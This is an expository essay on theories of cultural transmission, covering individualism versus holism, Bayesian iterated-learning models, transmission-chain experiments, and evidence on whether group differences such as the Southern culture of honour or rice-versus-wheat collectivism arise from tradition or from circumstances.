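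Kroeber made a similar case for culture in his 1917 essay *The Superorganic*. He pointed out that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, for example. Three botanists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance in 1900, after biologists had ignored them for more than thirty years. Kroeber inferred that the state of a civilisation determines when a discovery comes, and that it matters little who makes it.

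These cases suggest that no particular person was necessary, but they don't show that an explanation can ignore minds. Darwin and Wallace had both collected specimens in the tropics, and both said Thomas Malthus's essay on population had influenced them. Their minds may have been similar enough to draw the same conclusion from similar material.

### Explaining society through individuals

Max Weber, Durkheim's German contemporary, took the opposite view. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he held that a sociologist who speaks of a state or a company is referring only to the actions of individual people. He still thought such words were useful, because officials and citizens believe that a state exists and has a right to give orders, and this belief affects what they do.

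In the 1950s the British philosopher J. W. N. Watkins defended methodological individualism, the rule that social events should ultimately be explained through the individuals involved. He would call an explanation of inflation by full employment "half-way". A "rock-bottom" explanation would derive the inflation from people's beliefs, dispositions, resources and relationships. He also thought people could change any social tendency if they wanted to and had the right information.

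The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster defended individualism in the 1980s, largely because he wanted explanations to specify mechanisms. Suppose an anthropologist says that a village holds a rain dance every year because the dance keeps the village united. Elster would consider this explanation incomplete until someone showed how the unity leads people to dance again the next year. Boyd and Richerson's theory offers one possible answer, since united villages might last longer or attract more imitators, but a researcher would still have to show that this had happened.

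### What a tradition consists of and what explains it

Individual psychology may not fully explain a tradition, even if every part of the tradition is in somebody's head. Richerson and Boyd define culture as information that individuals have, so their view may seem to belong with Weber's. But they are defining what culture consists of, which may differ from what explains it.

The opposite traditions in the conformity model are an example. Each consists only of what individuals believe and do, but a psychologist who tested how newcomers learn could not explain why one population follows A and the other B without knowing what share of each population followed A at the start.

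A follower of Watkins can accept this, because the starting shares are also facts about individuals, those of an earlier generation. In this broad form, methodological individualism is compatible with the whole theory of cultural evolution, but it is a rather weak claim. A stricter version that allows only facts about how each mind learns cannot explain why the two populations differ.

The philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum raised another difficulty in 1955. Suppose a visitor from a society without banks asks why a cashier hands over money in return for a slip of paper. Nobody can answer without explaining what a bank is. An individualist can say that a bank exists only because customers, cashiers and judges have certain beliefs, but these are beliefs about banks and accounts. The example suggests that a description of what people think may have to mention the institutions the individualist hoped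 to explain, though it doesn't show that banks could exist without people.

Models of transmission can also leave out important relationships between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin's objection that evolutionary accounts of culture omit power relations and each society's particular history. For example, a tenant might adopt his landlord's religion to keep his farm. A modeller can represent this as a penalty for refusing, but would have to study landlords to find out how large the penalty was.

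### Sober's objection

Elliott Sober objected in 1991 that models of transmission do not explain why an idea appeals to people. This objection applies even if the models are correct. He discussed the fall in Italian birth rates in the nineteenth century, which Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman had studied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that women went from having about five children on average to two, a change that natural selection could not plausibly explain. Copying can spread a preference for small families, but a modeller has to assume that such families appeal to people. A historian wants to know why they began to appeal to Italians at that time, and the answer may lie in wages, schooling or child mortality.

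The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Dennett warns against assuming that people adopt ideas because they understand and endorse them. Darwin had noted that early breeders changed their animals without meaning to, and people may change their culture the same way. Richerson and Boyd reply that Sober assumes we can all tell intuitively what many individual choices will add up to. Sober had allowed for this in his article, saying that social scientists should study the models if their intuitions about populations turned out to be poor.

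Those intuitions could easily fail in a case that Alberto Acerbi, Magnus Enquist and Stefano Ghirlanda modelled in 2009. In their model, some people are open to new habits and others are conservative. An open person can learn to be conservative, but a conservative person has stopped learning and so cannot learn to be open. Conservatism can therefore spread even if nobody finds it more appealing than openness, in which case its appeal would not explain its success.

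Sober's objection is still a good one in the Italian case, where the change in what people wanted is the main thing to explain.

### Learning from learners

A researcher who knows exactly what appeals to people still has to work out how those preferences will affect a tradition over many generations. Iterated learning is a simple model of this process. Each learner observes what the previous learner said or did, infers the rule behind it, and produces examples for the next learner.

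*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) assumes that learners follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. A learner starts with a prior, how strongly they favour each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. They multiply the prior for each hypothesis by the probability that it would have produced what they observed, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. This gives the posterior, how strongly they favour each hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

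The learner then has to settle on one hypothesis. A sampler chooses at random in proportion to the posterior, so a hypothesis with a posterior of 70% has a 70% chance of being chosen. A maximiser always chooses the most likely one.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of samplers converges on the prior. After enough generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis is the prior probability of that hypothesis, whatever the first learner observed. To see why, suppose that one learner in the chain holds each hypothesis *h* with exactly its prior probability, *P*(*h*). The next learner will then see any particular data *d* with probability *P*(*d*), and after seeing them will choose *h* with probability *P*(*h*|*d*). Adding up over all possible data gives the overall probability of choosing *h*:

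Σ *P*(*h*|*d*) *P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d*|*h*) *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*)

The first step uses Bayes' rule. The second works because the probabilities of all the data that *h* could produce add up to 1. So once a chain reaches the prior, it stays there. A chain that starts elsewhere moves towards the prior, because the first learner's evidence enters the chain only once, whereas the prior affects every learner.

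The proof requires that every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other. If two languages had no utterances in common and their speakers never made mistakes, a chain of learners would keep whichever language it started with.

A prior in this sense need not be innate. Griffiths and Kalish count limits on memory and whatever learners know from other subjects as part of it. Some of that knowledge comes from other people, so a tradition that mirrors its learners' minds may partly reflect what they were taught, and not just human nature.

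### A worked example

Suppose potters use one of two techniques, A or B. Technique A usually gives a pot a round base, and technique B usually gives it a flat one. Each learner starts with a prior of 60% for A, sees a single finished pot, infers the technique, and then makes one pot for the next learner.

Suppose first that each technique produces its typical base 90% of the time. A learner who sees a round base multiplies 0.6 by 0.9 to get 0.54 for technique A, and 0.4 by 0.1 to get 0.04 for technique B. The posterior for A is 0.54/0.58, or 93%. If the base is flat, the same calculation gives a posterior for A of 14%.

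If the learners are samplers, someone who learns from a potter using A adopts A with probability 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 14%, or about 85%. For someone who learns from a potter using B, the probability of adopting A is about 22%. A chain that starts with B has a 54% chance of using A after five generations and a 59% chance after ten, and the figure settles at 60%. At that point, switches from A to B are as common as switches from B to A.

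Maximisers adopt A whenever they see a round base and B whenever they see a flat one, so each technique passes to the next potter 90% of the time. The preference for A never changes anyone's decision, so in the long run potters use A only 50% of the time.

If each technique instead produces its typical base only 55% of the time, a flat base is weak evidence for B. The learner compares 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 for A with 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 for B, so A is still more probable. Maximisers therefore choose A whatever they see, and A is used 100% of the time from the first learner onwards. Samplers still end up using A 60% of the time, because the quality of the evidence affects only how quickly they get there.

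Other priors give the following long-run shares for A:

| Prior for A | Samplers | Maximisers, typical base 90% of the time | Maximisers, typical base 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

An archaeologist who found only pots made with technique A could not tell from them how strongly the potters had favoured it. Maximisers with a mild preference and unclear evidence could have produced the same pots as maximisers with a strong preference and clear evidence. If half the pots were made with each technique, the potters might have had no preference, or they might have been maximisers who favoured A by four to one.

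### How a weak bias can become nearly universal

Linguists have long attributed the features that all languages share to strong innate constraints on what children can learn. In *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) challenged this explanation by showing that cultural transmission can magnify a weak innate bias.

Maximisers have this effect because they choose the language their prior favours whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose half of all observations give no information about which of two languages the speaker uses, and the other half are 95% reliable. Griffiths and Kalish's formula then implies that learners end up using the favoured language about 95% of the time, whether their prior for it is 51% or 90%.

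*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, an earlier conference paper by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, applied this to regularity. Each language in their model had four meanings, and each meaning belonged to one of four classes, much as verbs fall into groups that form the past tense differently. In a completely regular language, all four meanings belonged to the same class. Learners preferred regularity only slightly. Before seeing any evidence, they considered a particular regular language about 1.7 times as likely as a completely irregular one.

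Of the 256 possible languages, the four completely regular ones together had only about 2% of the prior probability. Yet maximisers who each saw ten examples ended up with one of those four 58% of the time, and those who each saw only three did so 84% of the time.

Seeing fewer examples helps regular languages because a learner can pick up a rule from any example of it, but can learn an irregular form only by meeting that form. Researchers call this limit on what reaches the next learner a bottleneck. It may also help explain why the ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses. People hear "went" so often that they learn it despite the bottleneck, whereas they would probably regularise a rare verb.

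*Simplicity and Specificity in Language* warns that a feature's presence in nearly every language is not enough to infer a strong constraint in the human mind. If strong and weak biases lead to the same languages, people with a strong bias gain no advantage from it. According to the abstract of *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, natural selection may then not act on the strength of the bias, and the genes behind it can drift.

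A chain of samplers reveals its prior only while each learner has one teacher. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, modelled a large population of samplers who each heard three utterances, with a 5% chance of error in each. Learners had a prior of 60% for one of two languages, and the population began with equal numbers of speakers of both. The favoured language settled at 60% when all three utterances came from one speaker, but reached 98% when each could come from a different speaker. With different speakers, even a prior of 51% produced nearly the same result.

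The starting point also mattered. With a prior of 60%, the favoured language lost if fewer than about 45% of the population spoke it at the beginning. According to Smith, this happens because learners who receive a mixed sample have to settle on one language, and they choose the more common one more often than its share of the sample would justify. In effect they are conformists, although nobody gave them a rule to follow the majority.

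Smith calls it "potentially unsafe" to infer learners' biases from the languages of the world, or to infer the behaviour of a population from chains in a laboratory. He also notes, as a limitation of his model, that its learners do not consider that the people around them may speak different languages. Learners who did might behave differently.

### Chains of people

People are not ideal Bayesian learners, so experimenters have run chains with human participants. Griffiths, Kalish and Lewandowsky (2008) use such chains in *Theoretical and empirical evidence for the impact of inductive biases* to study how far human minds shape the outcome of cultural evolution.

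In one experiment, 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette formed 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and predicted the height of a vertical bar. During training, the computer showed the correct height after each of 50 predictions. The student then made 50 more predictions without correction, and these became the training material for the next student in the chain.

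The first student in each chain learned one of four relationships. In some chains the vertical bar got taller as the horizontal bar got longer, and in others it got shorter. The rest started with a U-shaped relationship or random pairs. Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on the simplest pattern, in which a longer horizontal bar goes with a taller vertical one. Three others ended with the reverse pattern, and one did not settle.

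Earlier experiments had shown that people find the simplest pattern the easiest to learn, so the experimenters could compare the outcome with an independent measure of the bias. Without that measure, they would have faced the archaeologist's problem. The result still doesn't show whether the students were samplers with a strong preference or maximisers with a weaker one. The experimenters also acknowledged that they would need far more chains to map people's preferences precisely.

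Language is harder to study in this way because participants already speak one. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* describes the usual design. The first participant tries to memorise random labels for a set of pictures, and each later participant learns the labels the previous one produced.

Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith used this design in 2008. They told participants they were learning an alien language. It had labels for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. Participants studied only about half of the pictures but then had to label all of them. There were four chains of ten people, and nobody knew that their answers would go to someone else.

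The languages became much easier to learn, but mainly because they lost most of their words. In one chain, a single word came to mean anything that moved horizontally. Kirby, Cornish and Smith then ran four more chains with one change. When a participant used the same label for several pictures, the researchers removed the duplicates before training the next person. These languages tended to develop internal structure. In one, the beginning of a word indicated the colour, the middle indicated the shape and the end indicated the movement. A participant could therefore work out the right word for a picture they had never seen. None of the participants had tried to design such a system.

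Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, regard this kind of structure as an adaptation to the bottleneck. In computer simulations, the size of the bottleneck affects which languages emerge. This counts against the objection, considered in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, that the structure was in the learners all along and transmission merely brought it out. The two sets of human chains also count against it, because similar participants produced either a shrinking vocabulary or structured words, depending on whether the experimenters removed duplicates.

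The sceptic can still fairly object that all the participants already spoke a language in which parts of words and sentences have their own meanings, so they may have expected the alien language to work similarly. The experiment shows that structure can arise without a designer, but it is weaker evidence that structure would arise among people who had never had a language.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

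The labels and patterns in these chains only had to be easy to learn, but a tool also has to work, and its users can test whether it does. Some models allow for this kind of evidence. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), for example, each learner starts from a compressed version of a teacher's beliefs and then makes their own observations. Knowledge can then build up along the chain, whereas Griffiths and Kalish's learners all start from the same prior.

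Maxime Derex and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a tool could improve over generations even if nobody understood it. Their experiment in Lille used a wheel that rolled one metre down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) describe this design in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* and repeated the experiment in Gothenburg.

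Two physical factors affect how fast the wheel goes. The wheel is easier to turn when the weights are close to the hub, and an uneven arrangement can shift the centre of mass so that gravity helps it start. Participants worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts to make the wheel faster. They could see the last two arrangements their predecessor had tried, along with the results. Afterwards they predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

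In Lille, the wheels became faster along the chains and approached the maximum speed of 154 metres per hour. Participants' scores on the ten questions did not improve to match. In some chains, people also passed on a short written theory, but this did not make the wheels improve any faster. Most theories concerned only one of the two factors, and people who read them explored fewer alternatives. Derex and colleagues concluded that technology can improve without its users understanding the causes.

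*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, accepts that this can happen and says that selective copying of successful solutions is enough to produce it. If each person keeps the best design they know about, designs will tend to improve even if every change is a guess.

François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in Lyon and reached a different conclusion. They found that copying a predecessor's wheel could improve a person's understanding, and that people who worked on the wheel understood it better than those who did not. They think people need technical reasoning to improve a tool and to learn its principles from others.

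The Gothenburg experiment, with 90 participants in 18 chains, helps explain the disagreement. Högberg and colleagues graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4, with up to two points for each physical factor. The grades rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and higher grades were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the ten questions were unrelated to the grades or to wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues point out that participants had practised building wheels, whereas the questions asked them to compare finished ones. Derex and colleagues may therefore have missed some of what their participants understood.

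This criticism weakens the claim that nobody understood the wheel, but it doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. Participants who inherited a fast wheel may have worked out a better theory by looking at it. Experimenters could separate the two effects by varying either the theory or the wheel that people are given, while holding the quality of the other constant.

The Gothenburg experiment also had no group in which one person made all 25 attempts, so it cannot show how much better a chain does than one person who keeps trying. Högberg and colleagues add that participants chose their arrangements on a computer without touching the wheel, and that all of them had learned some physics at school. By contrast, a hunter who makes bows has handled wood since childhood and depends on the bows for food.

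How much people need to understand probably varies with the tool. In one experiment, participants with no training planned and built baskets, and *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* attributes much of their success to reasoning about cause and effect. Someone who finds a simple tool can often work out how it was made. They are less likely to manage this when the important steps leave no visible trace, as in processing bitter manioc.

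Understanding is also more valuable when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that people can maintain a technique without knowing why it works, but points out that they may be unable to adapt it if the usual materials run out. A participant who has inherited a fast arrangement of weights can reuse it on the same track, but knowing why it was fast would help if the experimenter supplied a wheel with five spokes.

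## Do groups differ because of tradition or circumstances?

In the wheel experiments, every chain of participants worked on the same sloping track, so the track could not explain differences between chains. Real groups can seldom be compared this way, because regions with different traditions usually also differ in climate, wealth, laws and policing. If one region has more fights than another, its men may have learned from their elders to respond to insults by fighting. Or people from anywhere might fight more if they lived there, in which case the difference would be an example of evoked culture.

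To distinguish the effects of tradition from those of circumstances, researchers look for groups that share one but not the other. They have studied people who left the region they grew up in, neighbouring societies with different ancestors, the children of immigrants, and farmers whom a government sent to grow one crop or another.

### The culture of honour

The best-known case is violence in the American South. Richerson and Boyd report that the South's homicide rate between 1865 and 1915 was ten times the rate for the whole United States at the time they were writing. In their 1996 book *Culture of Honor*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen attributed the South's violence to a belief that a man must defend his reputation, even if he suffers greatly for it.

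The pattern of killings fits this idea. In the rural and small-town South, murder rates are high for killings that arise from arguments between friends and acquaintances, but not for killings during robberies and other crimes. A general tendency to violence should raise both. According to Richerson and Boyd, white incomes, hot weather and a history of slavery do not explain the pattern.

Surveys provide similar evidence. Nisbett and Cohen asked people about men who had suffered affronts, some as minor as an insult to a wife. When the affront was more serious, southerners were almost twice as likely as northerners to say the man would be justified in shooting the offender. But southern white men were no more likely than northerners to agree with general statements in favour of violence, such as "Many people only learn through violence".

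Nisbett and Cohen traced these attitudes to herders from the fringes of Britain who settled much of the South and needed a reputation for violence to deter thieves on a lawless frontier. Henry (2009) reports that they cited as evidence higher murder rates in dry or hilly southern counties, which suit herding, than in moist, flat ones, which suit crops. This comparison alone cannot separate tradition from circumstances, because a hilly county may still be remote and thinly policed today.

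### Insults in a corridor

Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues (1996), in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, compared southern and northern students at the University of Michigan, which largely removed the difference in their present surroundings. The three experiments involved 83, 173 and 148 white male students. The southerners had lived in the South for at least six years and, on average, for at least 80% of their lives. The researchers checked how well-off the students' families were only in the third experiment, where the two groups were similar.

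Each student walked down a narrow corridor. In the insult condition, a man working at a filing cabinet slammed the drawer, bumped the student with his shoulder and called him an "asshole". The researchers then measured different reactions in each experiment. In the first, students finished a story in which a man makes passes at someone else's fiancée. In the second, they gave saliva samples for tests of cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, and testosterone, which is linked to aggression and dominance. In the third, a man weighing 114 kilograms walked towards them down the middle of the corridor, which had room for only one person.

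| Measure | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the story a violent ending | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which they gave way | 0.9 m | 2.7 m | about 1.8 m | about 1.8 m |

The table lists only the measures on which insulted southerners stood out. The insult did not change how southerners completed ambiguous words, judged faces or interpreted possible slights, or how strong an electric shock they agreed to take. Cohen and colleagues concluded that an insult matters to southerners only when honour is clearly at stake and the situation feels real.

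Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019), which reviews a textbook's account of the experiments, objects that they never tested whether the measures that showed an effect differed reliably from those that did not. The difference in anger was not statistically significant in the first experiment, and the later two gave weak and inconsistent results, although the textbook says that insulted southerners flashed with anger. The reviewer knew of no attempt to replicate the experiments. A later field experiment found that insulted people became angrier if they held strongly to norms of honour, but it compared people by their beliefs, not by where they grew up.

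The hormone results are also weaker than they look because Cohen and colleagues compared insulted southerners with the average of the other three groups. But if their theory is right, an insult should change southerners more than it changes northerners. The insult added eight percentage points to the rise in testosterone among southerners and two among northerners. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that neither hormone result would pass a direct test of this difference, though the corridor result probably would.

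The corridor result also has a weakness, since the large man estimated the distances himself and knew which students had been insulted. But he did not know which students were southern, and in trial runs his estimates closely matched the real distances. The result therefore remains the best evidence from these experiments that southerners stayed different after leaving home. However, refusing to step aside is very different from killing an acquaintance, and the experiment does not show how the students acquired the tendency.

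### Settlers and sheriffs

If a culture of honour is a tradition, it should have been strongest where the people who brought it settled. Grosjean (2014), in *A History of Violence*, tested this with county records. She compared recent homicide in each county with the number of people of Scots-Irish origin (mainly Scottish settlers and Protestants from Ulster) who lived there in 1790.

In parts of the South where the Scots-Irish share of the population was one percentage point higher in 1790, the homicide rate among white offenders is about 25% higher today. One percentage point was a large difference, about 30% of the average share. The Scots-Irish had settled in places with more literacy, higher incomes and less slavery, so poverty is an unlikely explanation. The population shares of other settler groups did not predict homicide in this way.

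In the North, however, Scots-Irish settlement does not predict homicide today, although the settlers were once violent there too. Between 1676 and 1800, they made up less than 4% of the population of New England and Virginia but 18% of the people who committed homicide. Grosjean attributes the change to the quality of government, which she measured by how early a county was incorporated and how widely newspapers circulated. Courts and sheriffs gave northerners another way to settle disputes, and the tradition faded. Where such institutions stayed weak, people still benefited from looking dangerous.

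This is better evidence than a simple comparison of North and South. Grosjean found that the combination of Scots-Irish settlement and weak institutions mattered. If either were enough to cause violence, counties with weak institutions should be violent whoever settled there, or the descendants of the Scots-Irish should be violent everywhere. She also found that the link had weakened steadily since the early 1980s, and that older southerners of Scots-Irish descent held the values of honour more strongly than younger ones.

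Other studies of homicide have given the theory less support. Cohen (1998) reasoned that close communities would pass on and enforce local norms. He reported that strong family and community ties went with more argument-related killings in the South and West but fewer in the North. Rivera, Chu and Loftin (2002), in *Do Strong Communities Increase Homicide?*, found that this result came from a few counties with unusual figures. They concluded that the data did not support the culture-of-honour explanation for regional differences in homicide.

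The evidence from other countries is mixed. *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* (Cao, Enke and colleagues, 2021) found that the descendants of herders experience more armed conflict, particularly retaliatory conflict, and emphasise revenge more in surveys and folklore. But a 2013 comparison of national homicide rates found little sign that herding raises them. Both results could be right if herding traditions affect feuds between groups more than killings between individuals, though nobody predicted this.

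### Comparing 172 societies

The culture of honour is a single tradition, and researchers may have picked it because it looked promising. *Behavioural variation in 172 small-scale societies* (Mathew and Perreault, 2015) examined 457 behaviours. It used an existing database of Native American societies in western North America, which records whether each society had a given practice, such as adding salt to food.

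For each behaviour, Mathew and Perreault asked whether the societies that shared it also had similar surroundings, spoke related languages or lived near one another. They counted language and proximity as cultural history, because related languages are a sign of common ancestors and neighbours can borrow behaviours from each other. If desert peoples behave alike whatever language they speak, ecology is probably important. But peoples who speak related languages and behave alike in both desert and forest have probably inherited the behaviour from a common source.

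The researchers used a computer to test all 131,071 combinations of 17 factors and find the one that best predicted each behaviour. They then added up the sizes of the effects in each category. Cultural history had the larger total for 70% of the behaviours. Older divisions of the language tree also seemed to matter more than recent ones, which suggested that some traditions had lasted for thousands of years.

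Towner, Grote and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *Problems modelling behavioural variation across Western North American Indian societies*, tried to reproduce the analysis and judged that no reliable conclusion could be drawn from it. Their most important objection is that, by their count, 11 of the 17 factors described cultural history and only six described ecology. Even a factor unrelated to a behaviour will have some small estimated effect by chance. When the signs are ignored, these chance effects cannot cancel out, and their average size is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. Eleven irrelevant factors would therefore add up to about 8.8 standard deviations and six to about 4.8, so culture would appear almost twice as important as ecology even if neither mattered.

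The same problem affects the finding about ancient traditions. The deepest levels of the language tree had eight factors and the most recent had three, so the deepest levels would have had larger totals anyway.

Mathew and Perreault replied that their procedure penalises every extra factor and so leaves out most useless ones. This is only a partial answer, because the penalty still lets through roughly one useless factor in six. If all the factors were useless, on average nearly two of the eleven would be kept, compared with one of the six. A better answer is that they repeated the analysis with a correction for the number of factors and got the same result.

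Towner and colleagues also found that some calculations had failed. Twenty-four of the 457 never settled on an answer, and the estimated effects for salt in food were larger than a million billion. Mathew and Perreault removed the 29 behaviours with extreme values, and their overall result again stayed the same. They said less about how their method of summarising distances distorted the societies' locations. It gave some societies at quite different latitudes almost the same position on one of its scales, so the estimates of how much neighbours resembled one another may be wrong.

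The two sides also disagree about what the comparison means. Towner and colleagues object to setting culture against ecology at all, because people use social learning to adapt to their environment. Mathew and Perreault answer that they had allowed for this. If a society moves to the coast and its members quickly learn from each other how to fish, the analysis counts that as an effect of ecology, so their figure for culture is if anything too low. But the figure can also be too high, because neighbouring societies may share a disease or a kind of soil that the database does not record, and the analysis would then count the resulting similarity as an effect of history.

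The best combination for almost every behaviour included both ecology and cultural history, and none of the criticisms gives a reason to doubt that both matter. The title of Mathew and Perreault's reply calls cultural history "the main determinant of human behaviour", but that claim needs much more confidence in the totals than the exchange supports. It also rests on evidence from only one region of the world.

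### Neighbours are not independent

Maps cause a more general problem. Morgan Kelly's economics paper *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) examines it in research that links events in the distant past to how people in the same places live now.

Suppose a researcher studies 1,000 counties, grouped into 50 blocks of 20 neighbours. Every county in a block had the same settlers, and homicide rates within a block have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 counties then provide about as much evidence about the settlers' effect as 95 unrelated counties would, because data from neighbouring counties largely overlap. If the researcher ignores this, an effect may seem to be four standard errors from zero, which would be overwhelming evidence. The correct figure would be about 1.2, which often occurs by chance.

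Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical factor in each with random values that were similar in nearby places. In most of the studies, these random values often predicted the modern outcome better than the real history did.

This makes a strong statistical link between old and new maps weaker evidence than it appears, though traditions may still persist. Grosjean's study is less vulnerable to this problem because she compared counties within the same state and found no similar link for other settlers or for killings unrelated to honour. A random pattern could still pass such checks by chance, but it is less likely to pass several than one.

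### The children of immigrants

One way to separate tradition from circumstances is to study people who live in the same place but whose ancestors lived in different ones. A woman born in the United States to Italian parents has the same laws, schools and employers around her as one born to Swedish parents. If the two differ in the same way that women in Italy and Sweden do, their present surroundings cannot easily explain the difference.

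The economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli used this idea in *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility* (2009). They used the 1970 US census to find US-born women aged 30 to 40 whose parents were born abroad. They then looked up how many women had jobs in the parents' country in 1950, and how many children women there had.

The daughters worked about 7.5% more hours a week if women's employment in their parents' country was one standard deviation higher, and had about 14% more children if fertility there was one standard deviation higher. These effects were larger for groups whose members tended to live in the same neighbourhoods, as one would expect if women learned from their community as well as from their parents.

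Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn looked much further back in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They tested the economist Ester Boserup's old idea that the plough shaped beliefs about women's work. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with childcare, so men did the work in the fields, which may have led people to think that women belonged at home. Across countries, women's participation in paid work was roughly ten percentage points lower where people's ancestors had used the plough. That comparison is open to Kelly's criticism, but they found the same tendency among the daughters of immigrants in the United States, few of whom had probably ever lived around plough farming.

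However, emigrants are not a random sample of their country, and this can bias estimates of tradition's effect in either direction. For example, most women might have jobs in one country and few in another. If the emigrants from both come mainly from families where women work, their daughters in America will behave alike, and a researcher will underestimate the effect of tradition. If the emigrants from the second country come mainly from its most conservative villages, their daughters will differ from those of the first country's emigrants by more than the two countries differ, and the researcher will overestimate it.

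Parents may pass on money or a poor education as well as beliefs, and employers may treat some nationalities worse than others. Fernández and Fogli controlled for schooling and the husband's characteristics, and they considered it unlikely that unmeasured skills or contacts explained their results. Still, a study with thousands of women has far fewer countries of origin, and the number of countries matters more for judging the effect of ancestry.

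The immigrant studies are nevertheless stronger evidence for tradition than the comparisons of regions, because they rule out the most obvious rival explanation. They also suggest that the influence of tradition is limited, since daughters whose working hours differ by 7.5% have kept something from their parents' country but have adapted in many other ways.

### Rice and wheat on two state farms

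Studies of immigrants compare people with different traditions in the same surroundings. The Chinese government made the opposite comparison possible in the 1950s, when it founded two state farms 56 kilometres apart in Ningxia, in northern China. The farms have almost the same temperature and rainfall, but one grows rice and the other wheat. The rice farm can flood its fields from the Yellow River, while most of the wheat farm lies 50 to 100 metres above the river, where irrigation is too expensive.

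Rice needs about twice as much labour as wheat, and neighbours have to coordinate their water use. According to the rice theory of culture, this makes people more collectivistic, meaning they put more weight on close relationships and the duties that go with them. Earlier tests compared southern China, which grows rice, with the wheat-growing north, but these regions differ in many other ways. In *Does rice farming shape individualism and innovation?*, Ruan, Xie and Zhang also criticised the best-known comparison for using biased samples.

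The government sent veterans, ordinary citizens and young people from the cities to the two farms without much regard for their skills. Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, tested 234 farmers there, only one of whom was born in a province that mostly grows rice. They used three tasks:

- Farmers drew circles for themselves and their relatives or friends. A large circle for oneself counted as a sign of individualism.
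- They imagined business deals with an honest or dishonest friend or stranger, and could pay to reward or punish them. Better treatment of the friend for the same conduct counted as loyalty, or nepotism.
- They decided which two of three things belonged together. Someone who paired a rabbit with a carrot was thinking about relationships, and someone who paired it with a cat was thinking about categories.

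The rice farmers drew themselves smaller in relation to their families, favoured friends more and chose more pairs based on relationships. The correlations between farm and result were 0.18, 0.18 and 0.15 respectively. A correlation of 0.18 means that the farm people live on accounts for about 3% of the variation between them in that result. When farmers drew friends instead of relatives, the difference was even smaller and not statistically significant.

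The result for pairing also depended on adjusting for age, mothers' education and other characteristics. Without those adjustments, the difference between the farms almost disappeared. Adjusting is reasonable, because older farmers chose many more relationship pairs than younger ones. But Talhelm and Dong had not registered their analysis in advance, and they could not choose farmers at random.

A more basic limit is that there are only two farms. Settlers were assigned to them more or less at random, but their descendants have lived under different managers and among different neighbours for about 60 years. If one farm once had a leader who encouraged cooperation, researchers could not separate the leader's influence from that of rice, even by studying more farmers at both farms.

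If the crop is responsible for the difference, the study is evidence against one version of the case for tradition, in which people inherit the difference from rice-growing ancestors. Nearly all the farmers and their parents came from wheat provinces, so something about life on the farms created the difference within a lifetime.

But people may not simply be responding to the work they currently do. To save water, the rice farm makes about a third of its farmers grow other crops each year, in rotation. In the year of the tests, 38% of the participants from the rice farm grew no rice, and their answers were similar to those of the participants who grew it. Talhelm and Dong suggest that the community's norms matter more than recent experience. Almost three-quarters of the participants had grown up on the farms, so most could have learned these norms as children.

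The rotation cannot show whether tradition or circumstances explain the difference, because a farmer who grows maize this year grew rice before, will probably grow it again, and still needs good relations with the neighbours. A better test would be to follow people on the farm who never work in the fields, or the children if the farm stops growing rice altogether.

*Is Rice Farming Still Shaping The Way People Think?* describes something close to the first test, using students in China who do not farm. After some of them moved to a different region, their style of thinking became more like the locals'. Social learning is a natural explanation, but the newcomers may also have been responding to new teachers, cities and daily routines.

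Talhelm and Dong found that the difference in relationship pairs between the farms was 28% of the difference between northern and southern China. They attribute the rest to institutions that developed over many generations in the south, such as family clans. If they are right, circumstances can start a difference between groups and tradition can enlarge it. However, genes, climate or flaws in the earlier samples could explain part of the remaining 72%.

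### Are cultures becoming more alike?

If present circumstances decided people's values, countries whose ways of life grew more similar should also come to hold more similar values. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* discusses surveys from 1981 to 2022 in which people answered questions about 40 values, such as whether children should learn obedience. Variation between countries rose by 28% across all the questions and by 42% for obedience. The surveys added countries over time, but variation also rose among the countries that took part throughout.

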